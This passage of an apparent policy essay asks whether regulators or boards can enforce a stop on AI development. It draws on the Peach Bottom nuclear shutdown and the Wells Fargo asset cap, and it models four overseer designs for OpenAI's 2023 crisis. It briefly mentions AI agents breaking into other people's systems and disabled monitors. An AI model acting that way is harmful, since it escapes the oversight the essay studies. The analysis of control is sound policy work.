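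If evaluators chosen and paid by developers reported as many planted faults as randomly assigned evaluators did, this would support the view that reputation is enough to keep them honest. If they recorded the faults in their private notes but left them out of their reports, supporters of legal rules would have strong evidence that dependence on developers distorts findings. But a fault such as a switched-off monitor costs a developer little to fix, and evaluators who reported it might still hesitate to publish a finding that could keep the developer's most profitable model off the market.

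## Whether a power to stop development would survive its use

Even after an honest report that a profitable model is dangerous, someone has to order the developer to stop, and the order has to survive opposition from people who lose money by it. OpenAI's board couldn't make its dismissal of Altman last a week. American regulators have kept costly orders in force for two years in nuclear power and for seven years in banking.

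### The shutdown of Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 24 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants, heard that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor that was running, as the other was already off for refuelling. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control room staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or neglected their duties over at least five months, and managers either knew or should have known.

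The NRC said it ordered the shutdown because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" of safe operation, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). It did not claim that an accident was likely, but the company had to restore that assurance before either reactor could restart.

The plant's owner was also under pressure from its industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects and grades their plants. Zack Pate, its president, gave INPO's account of events in a letter to a committee of the plant owner's board. The owner's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

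After an inspection in December 1984, INPO had warned the company's top two executives about declining performance. A year later it gave Peach Bottom its lowest grade, but the plant ran for another 15 months. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management, and when nothing improved, they went to the NRC.

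After the shutdown, the company disciplined operators and plant managers and told the NRC that the problems were mostly confined to the plant. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing" he had ever heard from Zech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). The company's chief operating officer told an adviser that the reaction was about what he had expected.

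Pate thought the trouble began at company headquarters. In December 1987 the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation, but gave way when he insisted that a safety organisation had an "inherent right to know the relevant facts". The files included an account of everyone in the control room sleeping at the same time. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote that the company had made its operators "scapegoats" while apparently holding nobody at headquarters accountable. He asked the company to send copies of his letter to the NRC, the plant's co-owners and its insurer.

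By early March Austin had retired. The board elected a new president and a new head of nuclear operations, and the chief executive announced he would retire in April, though he kept a seat on the board (Paquette 1988). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later wrote that the company had responded comprehensively only after "considerable prodding" by the agency and other outside organisations. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the commission allowed a restart in April 1989, under its inspectors' scrutiny.

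INPO and the NRC needed each other. INPO's warnings changed little while the plant was allowed to run. Once the NRC used its legal power to close the plant, the company needed to satisfy its critics, and INPO had the standing to tell the board that new operators would not be enough.

The company could not escape oversight. It could not move a reactor or choose another regulator, and running the plant without the NRC's permission would have been illegal. Staff who resigned could not take the reactor with them. Leaving INPO would have alarmed the insurer, which had asked for INPO's evaluation reports as a condition of cover. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* notes that INPO's grades affect what plants pay for insurance.

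INPO's severity counts against the view that industry money makes overseers lenient, since nuclear companies fund it and their executives sit on its board. But the other companies had a reason to want it strict. They mostly didn't compete with Philadelphia Electric for customers, and an accident at Peach Bottom could have turned the public against all their plants.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, admitted in 2016 that it had created potentially millions of accounts without its customers' knowledge. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. KAZU reported that the bank had about $1.9 trillion in assets and that the Federal Reserve had never before capped a whole firm's growth.

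The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) announced that every director of the bank had to sign the order imposing the restriction, and that the bank would replace four of them by the end of the year. The Federal Reserve said it acted because Wells Fargo had put growth ahead of managing its risks, and because weak controls had kept serious problems from reaching the board.

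The order let Wells Fargo keep taking deposits and making loans, so customers and staff had little reason to panic in the first week. The cap's effect built up slowly. If the bank would otherwise have grown by 3% a year (a made-up rate for illustration), the cap left it with $57 billion less in assets after one year and about $440 billion less after seven.

Wells Fargo could not escape the cap by changing regulators, a tactic some banks used before the 2008 crisis. The Federal Reserve supervises companies that own banks, whoever charters the bank, so Wells Fargo could have left its supervision only by giving up its bank. The cap lasted more than seven years. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it on 3 June 2025 after an outside review and its own assessment, and Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) reported that the bank's shares surged. The rest of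 the order ended in March 2026, after the bank had completed two outside reviews (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### An order the regulator held back

In autumn 2001, Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors were so worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio that they prepared an emergency order to shut it down, but senior officials held off on issuing it. When workers checked the reactor in February 2002, they found that corrosive fluid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel vessel, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*.

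The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had let the owner delay inspections by about six weeks, largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost the owner. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised that conclusion (ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*). If the inspector general was right, the NRC had the same legal power it had used at Peach Bottom but was unwilling to use it.

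### What a durable stop power needs

An overseer needs steps short of dismissing the chief executive. Before the NRC closed Peach Bottom, it had published a critical assessment and summoned the company's chief executive to Washington, and its chairman had met him privately. Each step warned the company and made the next one easier to justify. OpenAI's directors went from private doubts to a dismissal, which forced everyone to choose a side within days.

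There are many steps short of halting AI development. OpenAI told California in October 2026 that an emergency might call for stopping a training run, isolating an agent, cutting off its tools or network, or suspending a service. Anthropic proposed "circuit breakers" that could apply to one agent, one customer or a whole model. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, compares the two proposals.

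The overseer also needs direct access to information and a protected route for staff to report concerns. The NRC had both at Peach Bottom. Like OpenAI's board, it started from a tip, but its investigators made their own findings within a week, so it could publish them without naming the engineers. OpenAI's directors could hardly have published what they knew without exposing Murati.

The engineers who went to the NRC were contractors, and California's current law protects only certain employees of AI developers. On 18 November 2026, a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended extending this protection to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

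The overseer most needs reasons it can publish when the people under its order might leave. Employees who have seen the evidence can at least weigh it against the value of their shares. The overseer also has to decide in advance what it must prove. If it had to show that a catastrophe was likely, it could seldom act on the evidence from today's tests. The NRC's standard put the burden of proof on the company, which suits AI better but also makes it easier to stop a harmless model.

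The company must not be able to remove the overseer, and someone outside the company has to enforce the overseer's orders. Philadelphia Electric could ignore the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations for two years, but it could not ignore the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Davis-Besse case suggests adding a check on the enforcer, such as a law requiring senior officials to publish their reasons whenever they hold back a stop order that their own inspectors have drafted.

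Finally, the overseer needs control over something the company can't replace, such as a nuclear plant's licence. OpenAI's directors had nothing comparable, whereas Microsoft controlled the computing power. American law doesn't yet require a licence to train a frontier model, so computing power may be the best available substitute. OpenAI suggested that suppliers of computing power should share the duty to shut systems down, according to what each controls. A regulator that could order a cloud company to stop hosting a training run would have the leverage Microsoft had in 2023. It would have less leverage over a developer with its own data centres, and almost none over copies of a model that anyone can download and run.

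### November 2023 under four designs

Suppose four differently designed overseers of OpenAI each conclude, as the directors did, that they can't trust what Altman tells them. Each uses its strongest power on Friday 17 November 2023. The pending share sale and Microsoft's job offer stay the same.

The payoffs are invented numbers from the earlier example. Accepting the dismissal is worth 60 points to an employee. Threatening to leave is worth 100 if the overseer backs down and 50 if it doesn't.

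| Design | Strongest move | Who could defect, and where to | Staff: accept | Staff: threaten to leave | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original board | Dismiss Altman | Staff, to Microsoft | 60 | 75 | No |
| Trust that appoints the majority | Have its directors dismiss Altman | Staff, to Microsoft | 60 | 65 | Probably not |
| Embedded evaluator | Publish its findings | OpenAI, by ending access | — | — | There is no order, but the findings stay public |
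| Licensing regulator | Suspend new training and releases | Staff, to developers abroad; OpenAI, to politicians | 60 | 37 | Yes, unless politicians step in |

#### The original board and the trust

The original board had a 50% chance of backing down, so the threat was worth 75 points. A trust would probably be firmer, because its trustees have no stake in the company and can replace directors who waver. If this cuts the chance of backing down to 30%, the threat is worth 65 points, which is still more than accepting would be worth.

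But for the trust to prevail, published reasons would need to make working under a new chief executive worth just over 5 points more, compared with just over 15 for the original board. However, if the trust had rules like Anthropic's, the founders and staff might be able to overrule it lawfully.

#### The embedded evaluator

An evaluator couldn't have dismissed Altman, so he would have stayed in charge unless the board acted. But it could have investigated whether OpenAI's lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip a safety review, as Murati said Altman had told her. OpenAI might have claimed that the lawyers' advice was privileged and removed it from the report. OpenAI might also have ended the evaluator's access afterwards, but readers would still have known what the evaluator had already published.

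Such a report might have saved the original board. In the earlier example, convincing reasons were enough for employees to accept the dismissal. But the evaluator would have had to publish before that Friday, or at least before employees had committed themselves.

#### The licensing regulator

Suppose the regulator suspends OpenAI's licence to train and release new models until the company shows its managers report honestly on safety reviews. ChatGPT would keep running, just as Wells Fargo kept lending.

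Employees could still move to Microsoft, but Microsoft would need a licence too, and the regulator could ask it the same questions about Altman. Suppose this makes a job there worth 30 points instead of 50, and the regulator is only 10% likely to back down:

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30 = 37

Accepting would be better even if the share sale collapsed, because working at OpenAI would still be worth 50.

The order also doesn't depend on employees staying. If they all resigned, OpenAI would train no new models, which is all the regulator had demanded. The directors were much more vulnerable to resignations because they had ordered a change of leadership and needed employees to keep working under a new chief executive they didn't want.

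OpenAI's best remaining move would be for its executives to tell the president and Congress that the regulator was handing the lead to China. If employees thought this appeal had an even chance of working, threatening to leave would be worth 65 points (½ × 100 + ½ × 30), and the order might still fail. They would sign if they put the chance above about 43%. Some employees might also join developers abroad, but few foreign companies could have hired hundreds of them over a weekend.

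### Danger before release

Regulators usually know where a reactor is and whether it is running. They may know much less about a model that a developer uses only internally. A power that applies only to releases would not cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

Some recent proposals go further. Anthropic told California that the attorney general should be able to ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development once an independent assessment has confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. On 30 November 2026 Amodei called for a federal power to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wants developers to assess risks before every training run and before using a model internally (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)).

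Newsom's panel wants developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. OpenAI's confusion over stopping its September training run shows why a regulator might want to watch such a demonstration.

### Decisions within days

The NRC took a week to act on the tip about Peach Bottom and then gave the company another day and a half. That was quick for a government agency but could be much too slow for AI agents that are already breaking into other people's systems. Even OpenAI's own staff took hours to stop the September run.

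No outside overseer can be expected to act within minutes, so the first stop has to come from the developer. The overseer's job is to step in when the developer won't act, or wants to restart too soon. Newsom's panel recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The panel also recommended cutting the normal deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

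Under Anthropic's proposal to California, the state would need an independent assessment and then a judge's agreement before acting. This protects developers from hasty or vindictive officials but would probably take days or weeks. A law could combine speed with this protection by letting officials order a shutdown at once and making the order expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. Officials would soon have to show their evidence to a court, and if it was strong, the developer couldn't count on the order lapsing.

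### Rivals that carry on

Closing the Peach Bottom nuclear plant didn't make other plants more dangerous. Wells Fargo's competitors may have gained customers, but this didn't obviously increase the risk to the public. If one AI developer stops, however, a less careful rival may overtake it, and officials will hear this argument for as long as the order lasts.

Anthropic has decided to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer had a lead of three months, a six-week stop would use up half of it, and a shutdown as long as Peach Bottom's would last eight times as long as the lead. An order against one developer can therefore probably survive for weeks while engineers repair a particular fault. If the fault has no known repair,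 the pressure to lift the order will grow as rivals catch up, even if the order is legally binding.

A rule that stops every developer at the same point would remove much of that pressure. Amodei wants Congress to make all developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Business Standard reported that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research on improving later models. If a developer finished a frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of that research for about 8% of the time, and a 90-day wait for about half. Anthropic can shorten or drop its wait, and would have reason to do so if its competitors adopted none.

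Altman and Brockman also want common standards, so that companies that spend more time on safety don't fall behind. But an American law wouldn't reach every foreign developer. Amodei supports bills that would restrict exports of advanced chips and track the chips more closely. Those controls would give the United States some leverage over foreign developers, but only as long as those developers couldn't get comparable chips elsewhere.
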